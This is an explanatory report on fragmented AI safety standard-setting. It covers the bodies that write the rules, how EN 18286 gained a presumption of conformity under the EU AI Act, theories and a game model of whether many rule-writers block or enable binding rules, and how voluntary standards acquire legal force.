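# Many AI standard-setters and binding safety rules: does fragmentation block them or enable them?

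## Who sets AI safety standards, and when is a rule binding?

An AI safety standard is a document that sets out requirements or methods for keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. For example, it might cover how a developer records the sources of its training data or how a tester measures a model's errors. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The usual definition of a standard, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" and meant for repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which draws on interviews with 50 AI standards experts, adopts that definition but notes that some scholars also count rules from business consortia and open-source communities.

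Standards bodies, government technical institutes, legislatures and their regulators, and AI companies all write AI safety rules. Their rules cover overlapping subjects, and no authority ranks or reconciles them. This is called fragmentation. People disagree about whether it prevents binding rules from forming or helps them form, and much of the disagreement depends on what each of these bodies can do and what makes a rule binding.

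### The rule-writers

Standards bodies are mostly private non-profits where experts, chiefly from industry, agree on technical documents. This approach suits problems that industry has its own reasons to solve. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) cites the contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD, in which governments had little reason to get involved.

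The most prominent of these bodies for AI is SC 42, a committee that ISO and IEC run jointly. Its members are countries, each acting through its national standards body (BSI for the United Kingdom, ANSI for the United States). Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating countries and 25 observers. Each country has one vote, whatever the size of its AI industry. The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. SC 42 cannot force companies to follow it, and ISO does not check the companies that claim to. Private certification bodies carry out the audits and issue the certificates, as the think tank CEPA explains.

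CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to draft AI standards, including those the European Commission requested to support the EU's AI Act. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies. Most come from industry or research, but consumer groups can also take part. ANEC, a European consumer organisation, worked on the committee's first AI Act standard from the beginning (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*).

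The Commission's role in the drafting is a little unclear. According to its FAQ, its officials attend as counsellors and observers and take no part in drafting. According to a Council of the EU document, however, the Commission's AI Office participates actively in the working groups and continuously assesses the drafts. Either role is unusual because the Commission later decides whether the finished text gains legal effect.

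ETSI is the third standards organisation that the EU formally recognises, although the Commission sent its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC. It grew out of telecommunications, and companies join it directly instead of going through a national body. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are states, and its AI standards have mostly concerned the use of AI inside networks. IEEE is a professional association of engineers, and individuals or companies, not countries, vote on its standards. It has published IEEE 7003-2024, which sets out processes for dealing with bias, and is preparing criteria for evaluating large language models. None of these bodies can compel a company to do anything.

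Governments also run technical bodies that write guidance without making law. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, after several rounds of open consultation. NIST decides the text itself, without a vote of members. The framework describes internal processes for organisations that use AI and lists characteristics of trustworthy systems, but the Ada Lovelace Institute noted at the time that it pointed to no specific test for any of them. The framework is voluntary, and CEPA adds that it has no official certificate.

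National AI institutes are a newer kind of government body. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, test advanced models and develop test methods. Their staff decide what to publish. Roberts and Ziosi found that guidance and benchmarks from such institutes often function much like formal standards, and that the institutes work faster than the standards bodies and closer to the companies. But publishing a test method does not oblige anyone to use it.

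Legal duties that bind a company without its consent come mostly from legislatures and the regulators they empower. The largest example in AI is the EU's AI Act. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, amended and adopted it in 2024. Its most detailed requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and separate duties apply to providers of general-purpose models. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the maximum fine for practices that the Act prohibits outright, such as social scoring, at 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Few other governments have gone as far. In CEPA's summary, the United States relies on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance, Britain on its existing regulators,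 and Japan on a law whose main aim is to promote AI.

AI companies write rules for themselves. Several developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. A company's leadership decides what its framework contains and can rewrite it. Companies also work together through groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that publishes technical reports, and MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes performance and safety benchmarks. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described a general sense of being overwhelmed by the number of such documents to choose from.

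### How a consensus standard comes about

An ordinary standard starts when a national body or the committee itself proposes one, and the members decide whether to take it on. A working group of experts drafts the text. The draft then goes out for enquiry, in which the national bodies collect comments at home, and the working group revises it. The members vote on the final version, and the organisation publishes it if it passes. Consensus in this process means general agreement after an effort to settle objections, and doesn't require unanimity.

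EN 18286, the first standard JTC 21 produced for the AI Act, illustrates the process. It covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must run, including who is responsible for what, how the provider controls a system over its life cycle, and what it documents. The Commission requested the whole set of AI Act standards in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. A working group of JTC 21 wrote the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which went to the national members for enquiry in October 2025. DIN, the German national body, took public comments until 20 April 2026. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The standard was out by the end of July, and CEN-CENELEC marked its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

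Two further steps followed. First, members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt a finished European standard as a national one. Britain is still in CEN despite having left the EU, and BSI issued the British version on 23 July. The second step applies only to standards that support EU law. The Commission reviews the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Only then is a company that follows the standard legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Digital Policy Alert dates the citation of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026. Publication is easy to confuse with citation, and BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) advertised the presumption in July, almost three months before it took effect.

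ISO develops standards on schedules of 18, 24 or 36 months. EN 18286 was published about nine months after its enquiry draft, but 38 months after the Commission's first request. There are faster routes, including one in which an outside organisation writes a specification and submits it for approval under ISO's framework. Roberts and Ziosi consider even these routes slow compared with AI development, and they warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get the text they want.

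A draft standard can be open to "public enquiry" and still be sold. Anyone in Germany could comment on the draft of EN 18286, but DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists that draft for sale at prices from 149.80 euros. Finished standards usually cost money too, and they often refer to other standards that are also for sale. In November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho addressed the openness of the process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

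### Three measures of a binding rule

It is tempting to sort all these documents into binding and voluntary, as though a single switch separated the two. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, offer something more useful. They break the legal character of an international rule into obligation, precision and delegation, and treat each as a matter of degree that can vary while the others stay put. With one change, their scheme fits AI rules well:

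- Legal duty: whether the rule places anyone under a legal obligation, so that a breach is a matter for the law and not only for the company's reputation.
- Precision: how clearly the rule specifies what a company must do and in which circumstances, and so how little room it leaves for self-serving readings.
- Enforcement: whether a regulator, a court or some other third party can apply the rule to a company against its wishes.

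This report asks about enforcement where Abbott and colleagues asked about delegation. They were writing about relations between states, where a coercive enforcer hardly ever exists, so they looked at whether states had delegated authority to third parties to interpret rules, apply them, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. AI companies operate under domestic and EU law, with regulators that can fine them, so it makes sense to ask about enforcement directly. The drawback is that some delegation is no longer counted as such. When the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to work out the details of the AI Act, it hands over a share of the rule-making, but this report counts that only as added precision.

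The Sherman Act, the central US antitrust statute, shows that a binding rule can be imprecise. It imposes a strong legal duty, with strong enforcement through courts and agencies, but it forbids conspiracies in restraint of trade without specifying most of what that phrase covers. Courts have had to define it case by case. Technical standards are usually the opposite. Abbott and colleagues place them among arrangements that are precise but carry no legal duty and give no outsider the authority to apply them.

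A rule can score high on all of these measures without being a good one. A precise rule can be more lenient than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less than usual. The vague instruction slows them to 40, while a precise limit of 55 would not slow them at all. Abbott and colleagues also deliberately leave compliance out of their definition, so that researchers can ask whether making a rule more legal changes what people do. Likewise, a binding AI rule can be weak, or it can be strong and widely ignored.

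In the EU, the scores for a single rule come from different institutions. Article 17 of the AI Act creates the duty to run a quality management system, EN 18286 supplies much of the detail, and public authorities will enforce the duty. At the end of 2026 the standard was precise and had official recognition, but the duty does not start to apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

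### Managing, testing and setting limits

Standards cover different subjects, so a rule can be binding by every measure and still have little to do with how an AI system behaves.

Some standards concern how an organisation is managed. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems appear. EN 18286 is another, written for a specific legal purpose that the ISO standard did not fit. Part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission has endorsed, also concerns management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses at length a commitment under which developers allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and describe the allocation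 in their safety frameworks. These measures are worth having, but a company can follow them faithfully and still release a model that behaves badly. CEPA notes that the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates held by OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others mean that an outside auditor has examined how the company manages AI, but do not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

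Standards for testing a product specify what to measure and how to measure it. The US federal standard for child car seats, which is legally binding, runs to more than 18,000 words, and the Ada Lovelace Institute found that it even specifies the temperature at which to wash the test dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C). AI has no testing standard as settled as this. ISO and IEC have a technical specification that discusses statistical metrics for bias, but its drafters did not have large language models particularly in mind. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the formal standards bodies should concentrate on management and on problems that experts already understand, and leave tests for the newest models to consortia and national AI institutes, which move faster. This makes sense on grounds of speed, but it would leave the documents that deal most directly with a model's behaviour to the organisations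 whose output has the least legal standing.

The rarest kind of AI standard is one that sets a limit on acceptable risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguishes a standard that specifies a metric for dataset bias and a threshold the dataset must meet from one that only lists possible metrics. In 2023, a CEN-CENELEC project on AI trustworthiness was on course to produce the second kind, with only "example metrics". The accuracy and robustness standards that the Commission has requested might yet include limits, but JTC 21 was still working on them in October 2026.

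Agreeing on safety limits is difficult partly because setting a numerical limit requires a value judgement. Under the four-fifths rule used in American employment practice, hiring may be discriminatory if a protected group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the rate for the most favoured group. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom, because British equality law differs. If two friendly countries cannot share a threshold for hiring, it is not surprising that dozens of countries have not agreed on one for catastrophic misuse. Any such limits for frontier models are mostly in the companies' own safety frameworks, where the developer sets the threshold and usually also judges whether a model has crossed it.

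By late 2026 the main documents stood as follows.

| Body | Document | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC (SC 42) | ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI in an organisation | Voluntary; private bodies audit and certify |
| CEN and CENELEC (JTC 21) | EN 18286 on quality management for high-risk AI | Voluntary; since 14 October 2026 it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act |
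| ETSI and ITU | Standards for telecommunications and networks, some covering AI | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them |
| IEEE | IEEE 7003-2024 on bias | Voluntary |
| NIST | AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary; no official certificate |
| National AI institutes | Test methods, benchmarks and guidance | No legal duty arises from publication alone |
| European Parliament and Council | AI Act | Binding in stages: prohibitions since February 2025, general-purpose models since August 2025 (Commission fines since August 2026), high-risk systems from December 2027 and August 2028 |
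| European Commission | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which it endorsed | Voluntary; no presumption of conformity |
| AI companies | Safety frameworks | Company policy, unless a law or contract gives them force |

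## Why might many rule-writers block binding rules, or help them?

Political scientists were studying fields with many uncoordinated rule-writers well before AI policy became one. They call such a group of rule-writers a regime complex. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, use Raustiala and Victor's 2004 definition, "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". Trade, refugee policy, election monitoring and intellectual property each have one. Scholars still disagree about whether regime complexes help or hurt cooperation. Alter and Meunier (2007), in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, introduced case studies in which overlap sometimes helped powerful states and sometimes weaker ones, and could either make cooperation more effective or waste effort.

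Most of this research concerns states and treaties, where no authority can settle which rule wins. Alter and Meunier note that rules also pile up inside countries, but under a hierarchy. This difference matters a lot for AI, because a parliament can overrule a standards committee in its own country, but no one has that power over all the world's parliaments.

### The case that they block

The argument that many rule-writers prevent binding rules has four premises:

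1. When several bodies cover the same subject, states and companies can take an issue to whichever is most likely to give them the result they want.
2. People who understand both AI and rule-writing are scarce, so each new body takes experts away from the others.
3. Bodies that write separately produce conflicting terms, which make it less clear what anyone has to do.
4. A weak voluntary rule gives opponents of a binding rule something to offer in its place.

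If all this is true, each additional rule-writer should make binding rules rarer or weaker.

Much of the reasoning about forum shopping comes from Drezner (2009), *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity*. In his account, institutions restrain powerful states by creating focal points, outcomes that everyone expects everyone else to settle on. If there is one well-known rule, other states can easily spot a breach, and the offender's reputation suffers. But focal points only work if they are rare, and each new institution adds another candidate. Conflicting mandates also weaken the sense of obligation, and complexity makes compliance more expensive, which hurts rich states with large bureaucracies least. Drezner quotes Benvenisti and Downs (2007), who add that a powerful state with several competing institutions to choose from never has to commit itself irrevocably to any of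 them.

One of his examples is drug patents. In 2001 developing countries and humanitarian groups won a public health exception to the patent rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States then put stricter patent terms into its bilateral trade agreements, and in 2006 Oxfam concluded that little had changed. This is good evidence that forum shopping favours the powerful, but poor evidence that it prevents binding rules, because the United States used it to get binding agreements that were stricter than the WTO's terms.

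Judith Kelley's contribution to the same symposium is closer to what people fear about AI. She found that governments holding doubtful elections could choose their monitors more easily as the number of monitoring organisations grew. Russia's list of invited observers for its 2008 presidential election balanced Western and pro-Russian groups so carefully that a split verdict looked almost planned. An AI company can similarly choose among auditors or certificates.

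The premise about scarce experts is plausible, but the usual evidence for it, the large number of standards, is weak. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, analysed 517 entries in a public database of AI standards and found that ISO/IEC, IEEE and ITU each had more than 50. Some entries are versions of the same standard, so the true number is lower. A large number of standards is only a problem if many of them compete to do the same job. Many can also be used together, as in a single laptop, which involves over 250 technical standards by a count Schiff cites. Pratt (2018), in *Race to the Bottom?*, makes a similar distinction for international institutions, arguing that forum shopping generally reduces how much states change their policies where institutions can substitute for one another, but has a different effect where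 they do different jobs.

This kind of competition seems to exist in AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, describes firms that do not know which standards to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Rule-writers also face a dilemma. They can write a new text, which may improve on the existing ones but adds to the confusion, or copy an existing text, which keeps things simple but entrenches any flaws in it.

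The premise about weak rules displacing strong ones depends on how soft law and hard law interact. Hard law is high in obligation, precision and delegation, while soft law is low in at least one of these. Scholars had mostly treated the two as alternatives, or as complements, with soft rules filling in the details of hard ones or preparing the way for them. Shaffer and Pollack argue that states and other actors also use them as antagonists, adopting a soft rule to undermine a hard one or a hard rule to override a soft one. This requires a conflict over who bears the burdens of a rule, and a second institution where the losing side can promote a rival text. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. They expect such disputes to make negotiations over soft law more like hard bargaining, and to make hard law less certain.

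On this account, whether a voluntary AI framework helps or hinders binding rules depends on how much the parties disagree. Schiff says that companies have hurried to write their own frameworks partly to forestall heavier regulation. Showing that this motive had an effect would require a case where a legislature dropped or weakened a rule because a voluntary one existed. A framework written to head off a law can also help legislators write one, by giving them a text to borrow.

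### The case that they help

The opposing argument is that having many rule-writers makes binding rules more likely, if a few premises hold. The first is that nobody yet knows which AI rules work, so it's useful for several bodies to try different ones. Small bodies also move faster than large ones, and if one body stalls, another can carry on. Finally, a legislature that wants a rule can copy a draft that someone else has already written and tried, which is much less work than starting from nothing.

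In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Keohane and Victor made the case for experiment, arguing that a loose set of climate institutions could be more flexible and adaptable than any comprehensive regime states were likely to accept. They doubted, though, that it would cut emissions fast enough. Drezner himself had allowed for a similar benefit in Cato Unbound's *Thickening Global Government* (2007). He wrote that organisations that fear losing members to a rival have a reason to perform better, which might create something like a market for governance.

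Most of the evidence on speed comes from *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020). In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 percent. The comparison is rough because the later round had a much longer agenda, but it fits the common experience that large groups negotiate slowly. States also create new bodies when old ones are available. In 1999, for example, they set up the Financial Stability Forum even though the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the OECD already existed (Abbott and Faude, 2020, *Low-Cost Institutions*).

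Forum shopping can prevent a binding rule, but it can also create one when existing talks stall. Campaigners frustrated with the existing weapons talks moved to a separate process, which produced the Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Cihon and colleagues report that campaigners against autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. However, the Ottawa Treaty binds only the states that joined it, and several of the most powerful did not.

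The best example of copying comes from software security. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US government, a large buyer, took an existing format for these lists and made it a practical requirement for many suppliers through an executive order and purchasing rules, without a treaty.

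Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that states and companies often have good reasons to prefer softer arrangements, and that different degrees of legalisation suit different problems. A soft rule may therefore be a sensible first step. But experiments, quick drafts and spare forums only produce more texts. They can lead to binding rules only where someone has the authority to turn a text into law and wants to use it.

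### Should one body govern AI?

Cihon and colleagues asked in 2020 whether a single international institution should govern AI. They treated centralisation as a matter of degree, with trade near one end and the environment near the other. They used the history of such regimes to weigh the options.

The first consideration in favour of a central body was political power. Separate environmental treaties have worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to fix this. The WTO, by contrast, became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. The second was efficiency, since a single body spares small states and civil society groups the cost of attending meetings all over the world.

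The WTO example also suggests a risk of centralisation. If a strong central body makes negotiators in other forums censor themselves, it might block some binding rules on neighbouring subjects that fragmentation would have allowed.

But central institutions are slow to set up and can be brittle afterwards. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Getting more countries to join can also mean weakening the rules. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the weaker text applied to every other party too. Cihon and colleagues thought AI would be especially prone to this problem because the leading AI states are among those most averse to global regulation.

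In their analysis, forum shopping, coordination and regulatory capture could each favour either centralisation or fragmentation. Lobbyists can concentrate on a single institution, but having many institutions favours companies that can afford to send people to all of them. They concluded that much depends on the design of the central body, and that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". In the meantime, they recommended monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict one another, take steps to work together, and fill gaps without being told to.

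This survey is careful, but it relies on historical analogy, and one can find an analogy for nearly every position. It also covers institutions that govern states. It was not designed to show whether having many such institutions stops the EU or California from imposing binding rules on a company.

Later work has mostly dropped the assumption of a single body. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that many people now expected overlapping institutions, and that a 39-member UN expert advisory body had assumed the same in its preliminary report of December 2023. *Mapping global AI governance* found an emerging regime in which international organisations tended to handle AI within their existing frameworks. *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal*, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, identifies 2025 as the year the debate moved from the ideal of coherence to the reality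 of fragmentation, and recommends accepting that reality. Participants in a dialogue described in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) were more cautious, and agreed that fragmentation causes trouble unless someone deliberately maps and coordinates the pieces.

So the question has shifted from whether to have many bodies to how to manage them. But it's still unclear when having many bodies blocks a binding rule, and a simple game helps show this.

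### A game with two standards

Suppose two jurisdictions, Arden and Belmont, must each adopt safety standard A or B. Both would rather share a standard than differ, but Arden prefers A and Belmont prefers B, perhaps because each favors the standard closer to what its own companies already do. Each cell below gives Arden's payoff first.

| | Belmont adopts A | Belmont adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| Arden adopts A | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
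| Arden adopts B | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to holiday together but disagree about where. Shaffer and Pollack argue that it fits international standard-setting better than the Prisoner's Dilemma does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the main danger is that someone cheats on an agreement. In the Battle of the Sexes, the difficulty is choosing which agreement to have. Once there is one, nobody wants to leave it, because their own payoff would fall to 1 from at least 2.

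The game has two stable outcomes in which both jurisdictions adopt the same standard. It also has a third equilibrium, in which each chooses at random with fixed probabilities. This third equilibrium is a reasonable model of cases where neither side knows which will give way.

Let q be the probability that Belmont adopts A. Arden's expected payoff from adopting A is 3q + 1(1 − q), which equals 1 + 2q. Its expected payoff from adopting B is 1q + 2(1 − q), which equals 2 − q. Arden is willing to randomise only if the two are equal:

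1 + 2q = 2 − q, so q = 1/3.

Belmont therefore adopts A one time in three and its own favourite, B, two times in three. By symmetry, Arden adopts A two times in three. They choose different standards when both insist on their favourites, with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, or when both give way, with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, for a total of 5/9. With q = 1/3, Arden's expected payoff is 5/3 whichever standard it adopts, and Belmont's is the same. Each would have done better if both had adopted the standard it liked less, which would have given it a payoff of 2.

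Real governments may fail to avoid this even though they can talk before they choose. One reason is that a binding agreement lasts. James Fearon, whose work Shaffer and Pollack draw on, pointed out that states first have to bargain over terms and only then enforce them. If they expect to live with the terms for decades, each has more reason to hold out for the ones it prefers. The permanence that makes a hard rule valuable therefore also makes it harder to agree on. Soft rules are easier to agree on but harder to enforce.

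Stephen Krasner noted that a strong state can also get the standard it prefers by deciding who takes part, linking the issue to threats or promises elsewhere, or moving first. If Arden adopts A and cannot easily reverse it, Belmont's best reply is to adopt A as well, which gives Belmont 2 instead of 1 and Arden 3. This rewards early legislation, so rivalry between rule-writers could speed up binding rules even when their motive is to impose their own standards on others.

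So far, a mismatch has meant no binding rule, because both jurisdictions had to accept one text. If each jurisdiction can instead bind its own market alone, a mismatch produces two laws. With the same payoffs and odds, the number of cases with a binding rule rises from 4 out of 9 to all 9. The two jurisdictions share a standard in 4 of those cases, and each has its own in the other 5.

The payoff from a mismatch would probably rise too, since a law at home is worth something even if the neighbour's law differs. A higher payoff makes mismatches more common. If each jurisdiction gets 1.5 from a mismatch, the same calculation gives a mismatch in 5 cases out of 8. If each gets between 2 and 3, both always do best by adopting their own favourite, so they are certain to end up with different laws. Such divergence is a sign that each government can get most of what it wants without the other's agreement.

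A firm that sells in both markets must now obey both laws. Sometimes this is easy. If Arden requires a test every six months and Belmont requires it once a year, testing every six months satisfies both. If the laws contradict each other, as can happen with rules on discrimination in hiring, the firm must sell two versions of its product or leave one of the markets. Either choice is expensive, especially for small firms, but the firm is still subject to binding rules.

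### What the game predicts, and what would refute it

Fragmentation should block binding rules that need one agreed text, such as treaties and shared international limits on dangerous capabilities. It should block rules much less when any one body can adopt them alone, as with a national statute, a state law or a condition in a government contract.

Many laws, like the AI Act, impose a duty but leave much of the detail to a consensus committee. The duty will probably come first and the detail late. A legislature can recreate the coordination problem by making its law wait for the committee, which is roughly what happened when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI.

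It would count against the prediction if legislatures with the power to act alone often abandoned AI bills because other bodies were already writing rules, particularly where the bill did not rely on any outside text. It would also count against it if strict international agreements came sooner on subjects with many competing bodies than on similar subjects with only one, or if separate laws passed but had little effect because companies exploited the conflicts between them in court or threatened to leave any market that enforced its own. The threat to leave would probably work best against small markets, so a test that looked only at the EU and the United States could miss its effect.

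The absence of a law is little evidence of whether fragmentation blocks or enables binding rules. The game assumes that both governments prefer any common standard to a mismatch. It does not apply to a government that would rather have no rule at all, which will not pass a law however few standards bodies there are. Cihon and colleagues raised a version of this problem when they suggested that the obstacle to global AI governance may be geopolitical rather than structural. A fair test therefore has to compare governments that were about equally willing to regulate, to see whether those that needed someone else's agreement got a binding rule less often, or later, than those that did not.

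## How does a voluntary standard gain legal force?

A standard gains legal force when someone with power over a company attaches a consequence to following or ignoring it. That someone can be a legislature or a regulator, but also a customer, an insurer or a judge. The consequence is sometimes a fine, but more often a change in who has to prove what.

### The EU route

The legal basis is Articles 40 and 41 of the AI Act, together with Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standards. The Commission begins by sending the standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements to cover and sets a deadline. Member states vote on the request in committee and the standards bodies may turn it down, so the Commission cannot dictate the terms. The AI request took a year to settle. Pouget's *Standard Setting* records a first draft in May 2022, amendments from the standards bodies in June,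 a second draft in December and formal adoption on 22 May 2023. The AI Act was not yet law when the request was adopted, so in 2025 the Commission replaced it with one that matched the final text.

CEN and CENELEC then write the standards, and the Commission monitors their work. In its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry, the European Commission reported that seven of its officials were registered observers in JTC 21, and that in February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft. Hennessy and Mügge argue in *European standardization in flux* that the EU needs the experts' knowledge, but the rules are too political for it to give up control. They found that the Commission had, by its own admission, intervened in AI standards to an exceptional degree, especially on fundamental rights, and they warn that this could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation.

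Before citing a finished standard in the Official Journal, the Commission checks it against the Act and the request. It used to rely on outside consultants for this, but has kept the work in-house for AI standards. Member states and the European Parliament can object after the citation, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

According to the European Commission, the presumption of conformity under Article 40 shifts the burden of proof once a company follows a cited standard, so a public authority that doubts the system has to show that it falls short.

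A company can legally ignore the standard, but it must still meet the Act's requirements. Its technical documentation must describe in detail the solutions it used instead. Even if those solutions are good, the company will have to persuade a regulator of that without relying on a text the regulator has already accepted.

Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside assessor, if it has applied harmonised standards. For high-risk AI in these products, the AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's technical requirements for such systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, kept this condition when it amended the Act. In October 2026 no manufacturer could have met it, because the only AI Act standard with a citation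 was EN 18286, on quality management. Once the other standards exist, manufacturers of these products that ignore them will have to pay for an outside assessment.

Not every standard can take this route. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, partly because the two texts define "risk" differently. ISO defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include a company's commercial objectives, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage its risks well by ISO's definition and still neglect the people its system affects.

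### If the standards bodies do not deliver

Article 41 lets the Commission write the technical requirements itself, as common specifications. It can do so only if two conditions are met, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 41* page. First, the standards bodies have refused the Commission's request, missed the deadline, or delivered a standard that neglects fundamental rights or does not match the request. Second, no suitable standard has been cited, and none is expected to be within a reasonable period. The Commission consults an advisory forum, and a committee of member states votes on the specifications.

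Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but a company that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. They are also temporary, because the Commission has to repeal them, or the overlapping parts, when it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

The standards bodies missed their deadline, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications and might issue guidance instead. Common specifications would let the EU bypass a stalled committee, but officials would have to write the technical detail they had asked the committee for.

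### Are harmonised standards part of EU law?

The leading case is *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (2016) decided. Irish Asphalt had supplied rock aggregate to a builder in Dublin, and pyrite in it swelled and cracked the building. The builder sued for breach of contract. A harmonised standard, EN 13242:2002, covered such aggregate, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU court whether it could interpret a document that a private body had written.

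The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, even though the standard is voluntary and privately written (RENFORCE Blog, 2017). It accepted that manufacturers could prove compliance by other means, but the standard still had legal effects because manufacturers who followed it were presumed to comply.

The Court held, however, that the standard did not bind the Irish judges on how to prove a breach of the builder's contract. According to EU Law Radar, national law alone decides whether a standard supplies an implied term of a private contract. Cuccuru's *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards* therefore analyses the judgment separately as public law and as private law.

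Lawyers disagree about the legal consequences of calling standards "part of EU law". The *Legal Opinion on the European System of Harmonised Standards* (2024) argues that the phrase establishes only that the Court can interpret standards, not that standards must meet the same conditions of validity as other EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, argues that because standards are part of EU law, the process of writing them must meet the EU's principles of openness and accountability.

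The Court moved some way towards the broader reading in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), decided on 5 March 2024. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and Right to Know, an Irish one, had asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards body, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people should be able to read the law that applies to them. It did not rule on whether standards bodies can hold copyright in such texts.

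The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards, but only once it has cited them. It argues that drafts, minutes and experts' papers have no legal effect and that the ruling does not cover them. On that view, the public gained the right to see EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, months after the last chance to influence the text.

### Incorporation by reference in the United States

American regulators can give a private standard legal force more directly, by naming it in a regulation and requiring companies to follow it. The standard then becomes law as if the agency had printed it in full. The agency usually proposes the rule, takes public comments and issues a final version, and the Director of the Federal Register must approve the reference. The standard must also be reasonably available to the people it affects. For example, the US crib rule requires full-size baby cribs to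 meet a named edition of a standard from ASTM, a private standards body.

This route gives a standard the most force, because following the text becomes the legal duty itself and the agency can enforce it. But the rule covers only the edition the agency approved. If the standards body revises its text, the old edition remains the law until the agency amends the rule. That delay is tolerable for crib standards, but a test for AI models could be useless before the agency finishes amending the rule.

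In Circular A-119, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, except where that would be unlawful or impractical. The circular, last revised in 2016, implements a 1995 statute and covers both regulation and government purchasing. It puts no duty on companies. To incorporate a standard into regulation, an agency also needs legal authority over the subject, and as of October 2026 Congress had passed no general AI safety law to provide it. For now, agencies can do this mostly in sectors that already have a regulator.

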